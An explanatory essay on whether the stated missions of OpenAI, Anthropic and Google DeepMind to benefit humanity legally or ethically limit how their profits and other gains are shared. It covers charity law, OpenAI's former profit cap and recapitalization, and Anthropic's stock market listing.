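# Does the mission to benefit all of humanity constrain how AI companies distribute their gains?

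## The companies, their missions and the kinds of gain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are among the leading developers of artificial intelligence, all say they build it to benefit humanity. All three have owners, or a parent company with owners, who expect a return. Whether the stated mission limits that return is a question of charity and company law as much as of ethics.

OpenAI, the plainest case, began in 2015 as a charity. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a company that investors valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company, and Microsoft, other investors, and current and former employees owned the rest. If OpenAI exists to benefit everyone, do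 those shareholders have a right to the other three quarters, or does the company owe some of it to people who hold no shares?

A company's mission is the purpose stated in its charter or founding documents. Its gains are everything of value that comes from its AI, including profits, share value, the use people get from its products and the money it gives away. The mission constrains how the gains are divided only if the company promised that its AI would benefit everyone, the promise covers who gets the gains, it legally binds the people who decide, and someone can and will enforce it. If any of these conditions fails, the owners can keep what they earn, even if the promise is sincere.

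### Three promises

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state a mission to benefit humanity. *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a legal study for the AI Now Institute, quotes the other two companies' missions. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and Google DeepMind's is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

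These mission statements appear in documents with very different legal weight. Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a corporation, while DeepMind's is on an "about" page that the company could quickly and easily rewrite.

OpenAI has reworded its mission statement. American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax form, and Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, compared OpenAI's forms over time. In the form for 2022, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, filed in late 2025, OpenAI left out both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Ebrahim is worried about the loss of "safely", but the other deletion matters more for how gains are divided, since OpenAI dropped the clause at about the time it was preparing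 to give investors ordinary shares. Even the older wording did not promise to share gains, because an organization that has no need to earn a return can still lack a rule about who receives one.

### Nonprofits, subsidiaries and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit is an organization without owners. It may charge for its work and run a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint. A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognizes as charitable, and in return it pays no tax on most of its income.

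A charity can, however, own a for-profit subsidiary, a company that it controls but that can take money from investors and pay them a return. OpenAI set one up in 2019 because its research needed more money than it could raise as a charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion at the start and, by Ebrahim's account, had invested more than $13 billion by 2024.

In the United States, the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, is mainly responsible for checking that a charity's assets are used for its purpose. A charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors misuse those assets, so the attorney general can sue the directors on the public's behalf. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. It spent nearly a year in talks with both offices before it reorganized in October 2025.

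That reorganization, the recapitalization, turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) named OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The directors decide how to balance these, as Ebrahim notes, and the legal form does not limit what stockholders may earn. OpenAI's earlier arrangement capped investors' profit, but the new shares have no cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the old cap, under which profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone back to the nonprofit.

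Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021 and has no parent charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its directors.

Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. Whatever DeepMind earns goes to Alphabet and, through it, to stockholders.

Lévesque argues that the three companies behave alike despite their very different legal forms. All three need enormous sums to train and run their systems, and in her judgment all three end up settling conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. Even if she is right about their conduct, that doesn't settle what the law requires. Directors may favor investors because the law compels them to, or because the law allows it and nobody objects, and a reformer would want to know which.

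### What a share carries

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it usually gives the holder two rights. The first is an economic right to a proportional part of any profit the company pays out (a dividend), and of the price if someone buys the whole company. The second is a right to vote, mainly in the election of directors, who appoint the top managers and decide whether to pay a dividend.

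Suppose a company has 100 shares and is worth $500 billion. Someone with 26 shares has a stake worth $130 billion, roughly the OpenAI Foundation's position at the recapitalization. If the company then sells 25 new shares to raise money, the same holder owns a little under 21 percent (26 of 125 shares) of a company with more cash. Investors call this drop in percentage dilution. Funding rounds usually cause it, so the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since October 2025 even as the value of its stake has grown.

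A company can separate voting rights from rights to profits by issuing one class of stock with strong voting rights and another with weak ones or none. OpenAI has separated the two almost as far as possible. The Foundation has special rights to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time, but it holds only about a quarter of the economic interest.

The Foundation's 26 percent stake measures its share of OpenAI Group's profits, and its power over the board does not depend on that figure. Ebrahim confuses the two in writing that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control. Through the directors, the Foundation can influence prices, dividends and the company's own gifts. But it has no claim on the other holders' money, so when OpenAI Group pays a dividend, roughly three dollars in four go to someone else.

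### Four kinds of gain

People can gain from AI in at least four ways, and much of the disagreement about whether a company "benefits humanity" comes from people having different ways in mind.

The most visible gain is the return to investors and employees. It comes mostly through the share price, so it can arrive before the company makes a profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a stock market filing that Lévesque cites. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they opened the next morning at $111.50, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). That report values the company at $2 trillion, while ABC 10News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives a lower figure. The two are consistent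 if ABC 10News used the sale price and The Next Web the opening price. On that reading, the owners became about half a trillion dollars richer when trading opened. This gain is only on paper, and the research firm New Constructs had suggested in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion.

These returns can spread beyond founders and venture capitalists. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reports that ordinary Americans could soon own shares in Anthropic through index funds, which buy a slice of every large listed company, and through 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many employers offer. This would widen ownership considerably, but it would still pay people in proportion to what they had already saved, and people with no savings would get nothing from it. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside shareholder,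 both bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, so they now also profit when Anthropic does.

Users also gain when they pay less for a product than it is worth to them. Someone who would have paid $100 a month for an AI system but pays $20 is $80 a month better off, a difference economists call consumer surplus. Company accounts don't record this surplus, but for free products it may be the largest gain of all. OpenAI means this kind of gain when it describes its ordinary business as mission work. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes that the business and the Foundation will both advance the mission, and includes among their joint aims making intelligence a tool that everyone can benefit from. An honest count of users' gains would also subtract harms. Ebrahim mentions several lawsuits against OpenAI in which plaintiffs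 allege psychological manipulation and wrongful death.

Charitable giving can reach people who are neither owners nor customers. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report on a tax filing, quoted in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (BeauHD, 2026). The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year.

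The last route is through government. Profitable companies pay tax on their profits, employees who sell shares pay tax on what they make, and a government could also own shares and collect the dividends. Unlike charitable giving, taxes don't require the company's consent. But the money goes to the governments that have the right to tax, and most of humanity lives in other countries. It can also arrive late, because a company that runs at a loss generally owes little or no tax on profits, however much its shares are worth.

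A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. One that sold excellent AI at cost and gave nothing away would serve its users very well but do nothing for charities. At the end of 2025, the Foundation had granted about one dollar for every $4,000 it held, though it had started that year with about $14 million and acquired its present stake only in October. Giving has since sped up. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing, reports that the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million.

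One kind of gain can also come at the expense of another. Suppose OpenAI cut its prices by $1 billion a year and sold no more than before. Users would gain $1 billion and shareholders would lose it, with the Foundation bearing $260 million of the loss because it owns 26 percent. Taylor presents this financial link as a strength, since the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more its charity will have to spend. That is true, but it also means that the charity's money depends on the same profits that enrich the other shareholders. Lower prices might attract enough new customers to offset the loss, which would remove the conflict, but this isn't guaranteed.

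### Timeline

- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- **2018:** OpenAI publishes its Charter, a short statement of the principles that guide its mission.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary and caps what its investors can earn.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees, Dario and Daniela Amodei among them, found Anthropic.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's nonprofit board dismisses Altman as chief executive and takes him back within days.
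- **October 2025:** The recapitalization replaces OpenAI's capped interests with ordinary shares.
- **2026:** Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from charity to business goes to trial.
- **June 2026:** OpenAI announces a confidential filing for a stock market listing.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in New York.

### Where the stock market listings stand

Until a company lists on a stock exchange, normally only founders, employees and investors it has dealt with privately can own its shares. An initial public offering (IPO) opens ownership to anyone with a brokerage account. As of early December 2026, Anthropic has held an IPO and OpenAI has not.

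Anthropic's shares have traded under the ticker ANT since November 19. The company raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, the largest in history according to *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (Mealha, 2026). A private sale at the same price was to bring in another $26 billion.

Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had submitted a draft S-1, the document in which a company discloses its finances to the US securities regulator before going public, but had not decided on timing. In September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes him calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given the public alarm about AI safety that month. Difficulty raising money may also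 have contributed to the delay. Radar Digital, a small trade site, reported on December 2 in *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) that the listing was still set for 2027 and that the company had about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted from private investors.

Listing a company on the stock market makes it harder to change how its gains are divided. Someone who bought an Anthropic share for $111.50 paid for a proportional part of the company's future earnings. If Anthropic later decided to give a large part of its profits to the public, that buyer, who may be a pension saver, would bear the cost, while an early investor who had already sold would keep all their gains. OpenAI's shares are still privately held, so it could write such a commitment into its terms before selling shares to the public.

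## What a promise to benefit all of humanity implies about shares

The four conditions for a mission to limit who gets the gains can be treated as premises: the company promised a benefit to everyone (premise 1), the promise covers the gains (premise 2), it is legally binding (premise 3), and someone will enforce it (premise 4). This section tests the first two, which depend on what the companies wrote. The other two are matters of law. A company can satisfy premise 1 but not premise 2. For example, a bakery that promises good bread for the whole town hasn't promised the town a share of its revenue.

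### What OpenAI wrote

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", and added that "our aim is to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". OpenAI had no shareholders in 2015, and the sentences that follow are about publishing research and sharing patents. The value its founders had in mind was mostly knowledge, which they could give to everyone at almost no cost. The announcement is therefore a less direct answer to premise 2 than it appears to be.

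The announcement also says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". This covers the technology but not the money it earns. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day of the announcement with the original ending, "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words. The copy on OpenAI's website still carries the 2015 date but no longer has "safely". The edit makes the wording of the promise stronger, since the original let OpenAI withhold AI on safety grounds.

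OpenAI had filed its certificate of incorporation three days earlier, and it later sent California a copy with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, the technology "will benefit the public" and the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The private-gain clause concerns money, but it restricts the charity itself, and OpenAI later took investors' money through a separate company. In the registration form, OpenAI went further and wrote that it wanted to ensure "that AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Spreading AI's benefits involves more than spreading AI, because profit is one of the benefits.

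OpenAI's founders were blunter in public. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which law professors, economists and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's restructuring, collects their statements. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Congress in 2018 that the question of ownership included "where did the dollars go?" and answered, "We think it belongs to everyone." When OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it wrote that it wanted most of the value it created, "monetary or otherwise", to benefit everyone. That is an explicit statement of premise 2, but it described the goal of the profit cap, a structure OpenAI has since replaced.

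The Charter of 2018 is more formal and says less about money. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all", and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, as a trustee does, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its stockholders. OpenAI also promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. This is the closest the Charter comes to addressing insiders' own money, but it covers how they make decisions and doesn't limit what they may earn.

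Under its Charter, OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", which makes it hard to define the mission in terms of profit. Suppose a rival used OpenAI's research to help build AGI and gave everyone cheap access to it, and OpenAI then went bankrupt. The mission would have succeeded by the Charter's standard, even though OpenAI had no profits to share. Profits are therefore at most a means to the mission, so investors can't present their own returns as part of it.

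### The words OpenAI dropped

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's tax forms from 2016 to 2024. In the 2018 form, OpenAI dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. It cut "as a whole" after "humanity" in 2020, changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to building and deploying it itself in 2021, and added "safely" in 2022. Throughout these changes, it kept the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. In the 2024 form, it replaced the whole statement with the one-sentence mission it uses today.

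Most of the coverage was about the loss of "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) wrongly reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, though the earlier forms did mention "safe AI technology". For the division of gains, the loss of "widely and evenly distributed" matters more than the loss of "safely" or of the clause about financial return, because that phrase was the closest thing the forms had to a rule about who benefits.

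The change may have an innocent explanation. The new sentence had been in the Charter since 2018 and, according to the open letter, in the amended certificate of incorporation since April 2020, so OpenAI may simply have copied its legal purpose into the tax form. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". On that account, distributing the benefits evenly was only ever a method, which the company could exchange for another. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) compares this to a friend who lectures everyone for years that eating meat endangers humanity, then orders a steak and explains that saving humanity may not require a vegan diet after all. The friend could be right, but anyone who had given up meat on his advice would want to know what changed his mind.

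### Which texts count in law

Only some of these texts bind anyone today. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the two restructuring agreements, defines the mission as the one in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation and gives OpenAI Group the same mission. OpenAI Group must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission, but the memorandum does not separately require it to follow the Charter. The Charter had more force under Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), a contract for investors in OpenAI's business, in which the mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit.

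The memorandum's one strict rule is that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The memorandum has no equivalent rule for prices, dividends or gifts, so the directors may weigh those interests against the mission on these questions.

Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, a secondary account, reports that OpenAI's newer 2026 principles contain fewer commitments by the company and more suggestions for others, including that governments consider new economic structures. If that account is accurate, OpenAI now sees distributing the gains as at least partly a job for governments.

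Anthropic's legal text is shorter and has changed less. Its 2021 certificate, quoted by Willison (2026), gave its purpose as developing advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". That list omits "economic". Later versions have "long term benefit of humanity" instead, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, keeps that purpose. Neither wording includes "all" or mentions distribution. "Long term" also helps a board that wants to keep the company's money, since directors can argue that a dollar reinvested now will do more for people in 2060 than a dollar given away. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's legal form as giving the board "legal latitude".

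Premise 1 therefore holds firmly for OpenAI, which promised to *ensure* that everyone benefits. It holds more loosely for Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they stated what their AI is for, and a company can sincerely pursue a purpose without achieving it.

### Four readings of "benefits all of humanity"

Premise 2 depends on what it takes to benefit all of humanity, and ordinary English leaves that open. "All of the village carried the piano" is about the villagers together, while "all of the village caught the flu" is about each one of them. There are at least four ways to read the promise:

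- *Total benefit:* the gains from AI, added up across everyone, are much larger than the losses.
- *No losers:* AI leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it.
- *Access:* everybody can use the technology.
- *Profit share:* everybody receives part of the profits.

Anthropic's "benefit of humanity" easily fits the total-benefit reading. OpenAI's 2015 line about distributing AI concerns access, while its 2019 statement about monetary value comes close to a profit share, with the nonprofit receiving the money on the public's behalf. The readings can't be ranked from weak to strong, because a profit share doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. Someone who loses a $50,000 job to AI and then receives a $100 dividend has a profit share but is still worse off.

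Three invented companies help to separate them.

Company A sells a cure for a common disease. A course of treatment costs $8 to make and sells for $10, and 500 million patients buy one, each of whom would have paid up to $1,000. Together the patients gain $495 billion, and investors take the whole profit of $1 billion.

Company B sells an AI system for $10,000 a year, far more than most of the world can afford. It makes a profit of $80 billion and gives $60 billion of that to the poorest 600 million people on earth, or $100 each.

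Company C sells a cheap AI assistant to everyone and pays everyone a small dividend, making each person 2 percent richer. Its owners become so wealthy that they can outspend all other donors in every election.

| Reading | A: cheap cure | B: high prices, large gifts | C: small gains, dominant owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Yes | Yes, but smaller than at a lower price | Yes |
| No losers | Almost | Almost | Yes in money, no in political influence |
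| Access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Profit share | No | Only for the poorest | Yes |

Company A clearly benefits humanity, yet it shares its profits only with its investors. So benefiting humanity doesn't require sharing profits, at least not for every product. Company A also fails a strict no-losers reading, because it put the sellers of the older treatment out of business. Almost every useful invention leaves someone worse off in this way. Under a workable version, people would count as losers only if all of AI's effects on them over many years left them worse off overall, and nobody can check that with much confidence.

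Company B is harder to judge. It greatly helps people whom a cheap AI system might never have reached, including those without electricity or a phone. But a schoolteacher on a middle income can't afford the product and is too well off to receive the gift. If "all" means each person, Company B has left out most of the world. Its price also causes a loss that no gift recovers, because a customer who would pay $5,000 for a service that costs $500 to provide goes without it.

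Company C passes every test in money terms, yet it is the company OpenAI had most reason to fear when it wrote the Charter. On a strict reading, the Charter's clause on power doesn't apply to Company C, because OpenAI promised not to enable *uses* of AI that unduly concentrate power, and Company C's owners got their power from sales revenue. A remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives some support to a broader reading. Not for Private Gain quotes him imagining a successful AGI company capturing "all future value in the universe" and calling that "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". If the clause means what Altman meant, it limits how much a few owners may gain even when everyone else gains too. Anthropic's stated purpose doesn't mention power.

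### The case that cheap products are enough

The example of Company A suggests a defense for the real companies. They could argue that if people all over the world can buy a very useful product for far less than it is worth to them, the company has already benefited them, and who owns the shares is a side issue.

The best evidence for this view comes from a 2004 working paper by the economist William Nordhaus, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. He estimated that innovators captured only around 7 percent of the gain at first, and that competition then reduced their profits by roughly 20 percent a year while society continued to benefit from the innovation.

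A simplified calculation shows how those two figures produce such a small share. Let *a* be the fraction the innovator captures at first, *d* the yearly rate at which competitors erode it, and *r* the discount rate, which converts future money into today's value. If an innovation is worth $1 a year to society forever, its value today is 1/*r*. The innovator's shrinking part of it is worth *a*/(*r* + *d*). Dividing one by the other gives

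share kept = *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*).

With *a* at 7 percent, *d* at 20 percent and a discount rate of 9 percent, the innovator keeps 2.2 percent.

If AI follows this pattern, the argument over shares concerns only about 2 percent of the gains. Confiscating all profit would give the public that 2 percent, but it might well reduce the total by discouraging the next innovation. Anthropic's operating loss in 2026 fits the pattern. The defense is also consistent with the texts, since the 2015 certificate is about technology that will benefit the public, and under the Charter OpenAI can fulfil its mission without earning anything.

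How many people use these products and what they pay are factual questions for later. But even if the figures favor the defense, it relies on an average from the second half of the twentieth century.

### If AI replaces labor and few companies sell it

Nordhaus studied an economy in which rivals could copy most inventions and most adults lived on wages. AGI could change both conditions, which matter for different reasons.

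If the best AI is hard to copy and only a few companies can build it, they can charge more at the start and keep their profits for longer. If they capture half the gain at first and lose only 5 percent of that share each year, the formula puts their share of the total at 32 percent instead of 2.2 percent, with the same discount rate. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the result is very sensitive to them.

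OpenAI once planned for something like this. When it introduced the profit cap in 2019, it expected success to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees, and the nonprofit was to own the excess. Only value that the company captures can flow to the nonprofit, so a company that expected to keep 2 percent of the gains would have had less reason to plan for such a surplus.

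Anthropic's share price is more ambiguous evidence. At Nordhaus's ratio, a company worth $2 trillion would eventually bring everyone else about $89 trillion. Investors may expect that, or they may expect Anthropic to keep a much larger fraction of the value it creates than past innovators did.

The loss of wages is the more serious problem. Consider a bookkeeper who earns $50,000 a year and spends all of it. If AI lowers all prices by a fifth, the bookkeeper saves $10,000 a year, but loses the whole $50,000 income if AI also takes over bookkeeping. After earlier waves of automation, most displaced workers eventually found other work. But AGI in OpenAI's sense would outperform humans at most valuable work, so it might be better at the new jobs as well.

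People can remain employable even when AI outperforms them. Customers may prefer a human nurse or a human priest. If computing power is scarce, it can also make sense to reserve AI for the tasks where its advantage is greatest and pay people for the rest, much as a surgeon who types faster than the receptionist still employs a receptionist. If wages for such work hold up, cheap products will reach nearly everyone, and the defense is sound. But if wages collapse, people who own no assets could have little to spend on AI or anything else, even if AI is available to all at a low price, and they would depend on gifts, a profit share or the state.

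Even then, the gains might not go to AI companies. If many companies competed to sell AI and hardly any wages were paid, AI companies' profits would be thin, and the gains would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, perhaps land, energy or computer chips. A profit share in OpenAI would then be worth little. The case for sharing an AI company's own profits is strongest if AI replaces labor and only a few companies sell it.

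This is a particular difficulty for OpenAI because its mission is about AGI, and AGI as OpenAI defines it is the technology most likely to make cheap products insufficient for broad benefit. Selling a useful chatbot at a low price may be enough to benefit humanity today, but it is much less clear that selling AGI at a low price would be. The same objection applies less strongly to Anthropic, because its term "advanced AI" could mean almost anything.

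### What the directors have to decide

OpenAI's wording excludes some outcomes. If AGI made its owners immensely rich and most other people poorer, the total benefit could still be large, but nobody could honestly say that AGI had benefited *all* of humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described its vision as AI that benefits all of humanity, "not just a few". So premise 2 holds for OpenAI in a weak form, since the promise covers who gains to the extent that the gains can't go only to the owners. Even this is doubtful for Anthropic, because a board could read "the long-term benefit of humanity" as meaning the total benefit.

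Neither company's purpose clause contains a percentage, a date or a method for distributing gains. OpenAI's directors can choose low prices, gifts or a public dividend, or decide that selling the product is enough. They have to judge how many people can be left worse off if the benefit is still to count as reaching "all", and how much weight to give people who aren't yet born. Anthropic's directors have at least as much freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

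Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". For now, public benefit often isn't costly. A low price that wins customers can serve both the mission and the stockholders, so a board might set the same price whether it cared only about stockholders or only about humanity.

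## Charity law and OpenAI's profit cap, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's mission statements let its directors decide how the benefits of AI reach people, but two other rules were stricter about money. Since 2015, charity law has barred OpenAI's charity from enriching the people who run it. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI also limited by contract what its investors and employees could earn, and promised the rest to the charity. Both rules bear on premise 3, that the promise legally binds the people who decide.

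### Why a charity can't pay out its surplus

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann coined the term "nondistribution constraint" in his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. The rule bars a nonprofit from paying its surplus to the people who control it, such as its directors, officers or members.

Hansmann also explained why anyone would want such a rule. Someone who pays a relief organization to feed people in a distant country can't easily check whether the food arrives. If the organization had an owner, the owner could deliver less food and keep the difference. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. When nobody may take the surplus, the people in charge have less reason to cheat. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes his theory as still the leading economic explanation of nonprofits. OpenAI's first donors faced an extreme form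 of the relief donor's problem, since nobody can tell by inspecting a laboratory's research whether it is benefiting humanity.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) criticizes Hansmann's theory, noting that most dental practices are for-profit although patients can't easily judge a dentist's work, and that many universities are still nonprofits although rankings now give students plenty of information about them. It proposes instead that an organization's purpose matters in its own right. The two theories suggest different views of what OpenAI did in 2019. If Hansmann is right, a charity that lets investors share in its profits weakens the protection its donors relied on. If purpose is what matters, the charity could take investors and remain trustworthy, as long as the purpose still guided its decisions.

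American tax law makes the nondistribution constraint a condition of tax exemption. Under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, a charity's net earnings may not benefit insiders (founders, directors, top managers and others with influence over it). Lawyers call a breach private inurement, and in principle even a small amount can cost a charity its exemption. A broader rule on private benefit allows a charity to enrich anyone, insider or not, only as a side effect of pursuing its public purpose. For example, a research charity may buy computer chips it needs at a normal price, even though the chip company profits, but paying double as a favor would break the rule.

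Revoking a charity's tax exemption is drastic, so in 1996 Congress gave the tax authorities a milder penalty. If a charity pays a director $800,000 for work worth $500,000, the director has to return the $300,000 excess and pay a tax of 25 percent on it, or $75,000. A director who refuses to return the excess owes a further tax of twice that amount, or $600,000.

### What the rules allow

A charity can still pay its staff a great deal. Salaries are a cost, not a distribution of the surplus, and the law requires them to be reasonable for the work. Leading AI researchers command very high pay. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its research director, about $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax form for that year.

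A charity may also own a company with outside investors, as OpenAI does, but the rule on private benefit applies to its deal with those investors. If the charity hands over valuable research for too small a stake in the company, the investors gain at its expense.

In a 1998 ruling on hospitals that went into business with for-profit partners, the Internal Revenue Service accepted a venture in which the charity controlled the board, the founding documents put charitable purposes ahead of profit, and each side's return was proportional to its contribution. It rejected a venture in which the two sides shared control equally and the documents set no such priority. OpenAI's 2019 structure had the first two features of the accepted venture. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, the parties disputed whether the charity's return was proportional to its contribution.

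OpenAI took the rule on private benefit seriously enough to plan around it. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned online digest of the court papers in that case, describes a plan Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". A charity can reduce that risk by giving private parties less, but this plan would have reduced it by loosening the charity's ties to OpenAI's business.

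The larger limitation is that all these rules only bar certain people from taking the surplus. The charity can still choose any use that serves its purpose, which for OpenAI includes AI research. If the charity had earned $10 billion from licensing its technology, it could have spent all of it on larger models and market salaries and still complied with the nondistribution constraint. So charity law satisfies premise 3 with respect to insiders, who can't pocket the charity's money, but it doesn't give the rest of humanity a right to receive any of it.

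### Why OpenAI wanted investors

When it announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, OpenAI employed around 100 people and expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Vanian (2019), who reported the remark for Fortune, noted for comparison that United Way, a large network of charities, says it raises $4.6 billion a year.

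Few donors can give on that scale. Microsoft and other backers had the money but wanted a financial return, as Fortune (2025) explains. OpenAI also wanted to offer employees something like startup shares, but a charity has no shares.

OpenAI's solution was OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business as the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, who contributed money or work in return for part of the proceeds. Investors had no vote on how OpenAI was run.

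Early backers' claims on OpenAI's earnings depended on which entity they funded. Musk gave $38 million to the charity and, like any donor, had no claim on its earnings. The University of Michigan invested $20 million in the new partnership, under terms that meant it could receive up to $2 billion.

### The order of payment

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. The right to this remainder is the residual claim. It is worth little in a bad year, but it has no upper limit, so it is the best claim to hold if the company becomes enormously successful. OpenAI gave the residual claim to the nonprofit, and gave investors and employees claims with a maximum. In outline, the money was to flow in this order:

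1. OpenAI covered its costs and reinvested as much as it chose.
2. If it paid anything out, investors and employees received the money until each reached their cap.
3. Everything beyond the caps went to the nonprofit.

Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees, and they had to make up a majority of the board. The claimants in the middle step did not rank equally. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan's $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) reports that Michigan ranked ahead of Microsoft, but it doesn't give the full order.

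OpenAI announced that it would cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their original investment. Court documents from the Musk trial show some of these investors' names and investments, according to The Next Web. Besides Michigan, the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each invested $50 million. A fund run by the startup investor Y Combinator invested $10 million, and a trust belonging to the programmer Paul Buchheit invested $3 million. Including Michigan, these five investors put in $133 million, so their combined returns were capped at $13.3 billion.

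The $2 billion is the University of Michigan's cap, 100 times $20 million, which the documents call a target redemption amount. The Next Web and 24/7 Wall St. both present it as what the university's stake is now worth. But a cap is the most a holder can receive, and the stake could have been worth far less if OpenAI had never earned enough to pay that amount.

OpenAI negotiated each profit cap separately and did not give everyone the 100-times multiple. In 2019, it said it expected lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported in July that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. By 2021, Altman described the multiple as "single digits now". *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the evidence, takes this to mean the cap for new investors. It suggests thinking of OpenAI as a company that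 tends to negotiate profit caps, since "capped-profit company" implies one uniform rule.

### The notice to investors

OpenAI placed a warning in a large purple box at the front of its paperwork for investors and employees. According to the version in the 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC, through which employees held their claims, the company "may never make a profit", has no obligation to make one, and may reinvest all of its cash without owing its members anything. OpenAI later published a version on its website for investors in its main operating company, advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warning that it might be difficult to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

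An investor who had signed the notice could hardly sue OpenAI for putting research ahead of profit. Every investor and employee also agreed that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. As one example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, with reduced payouts to investors or none, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize.

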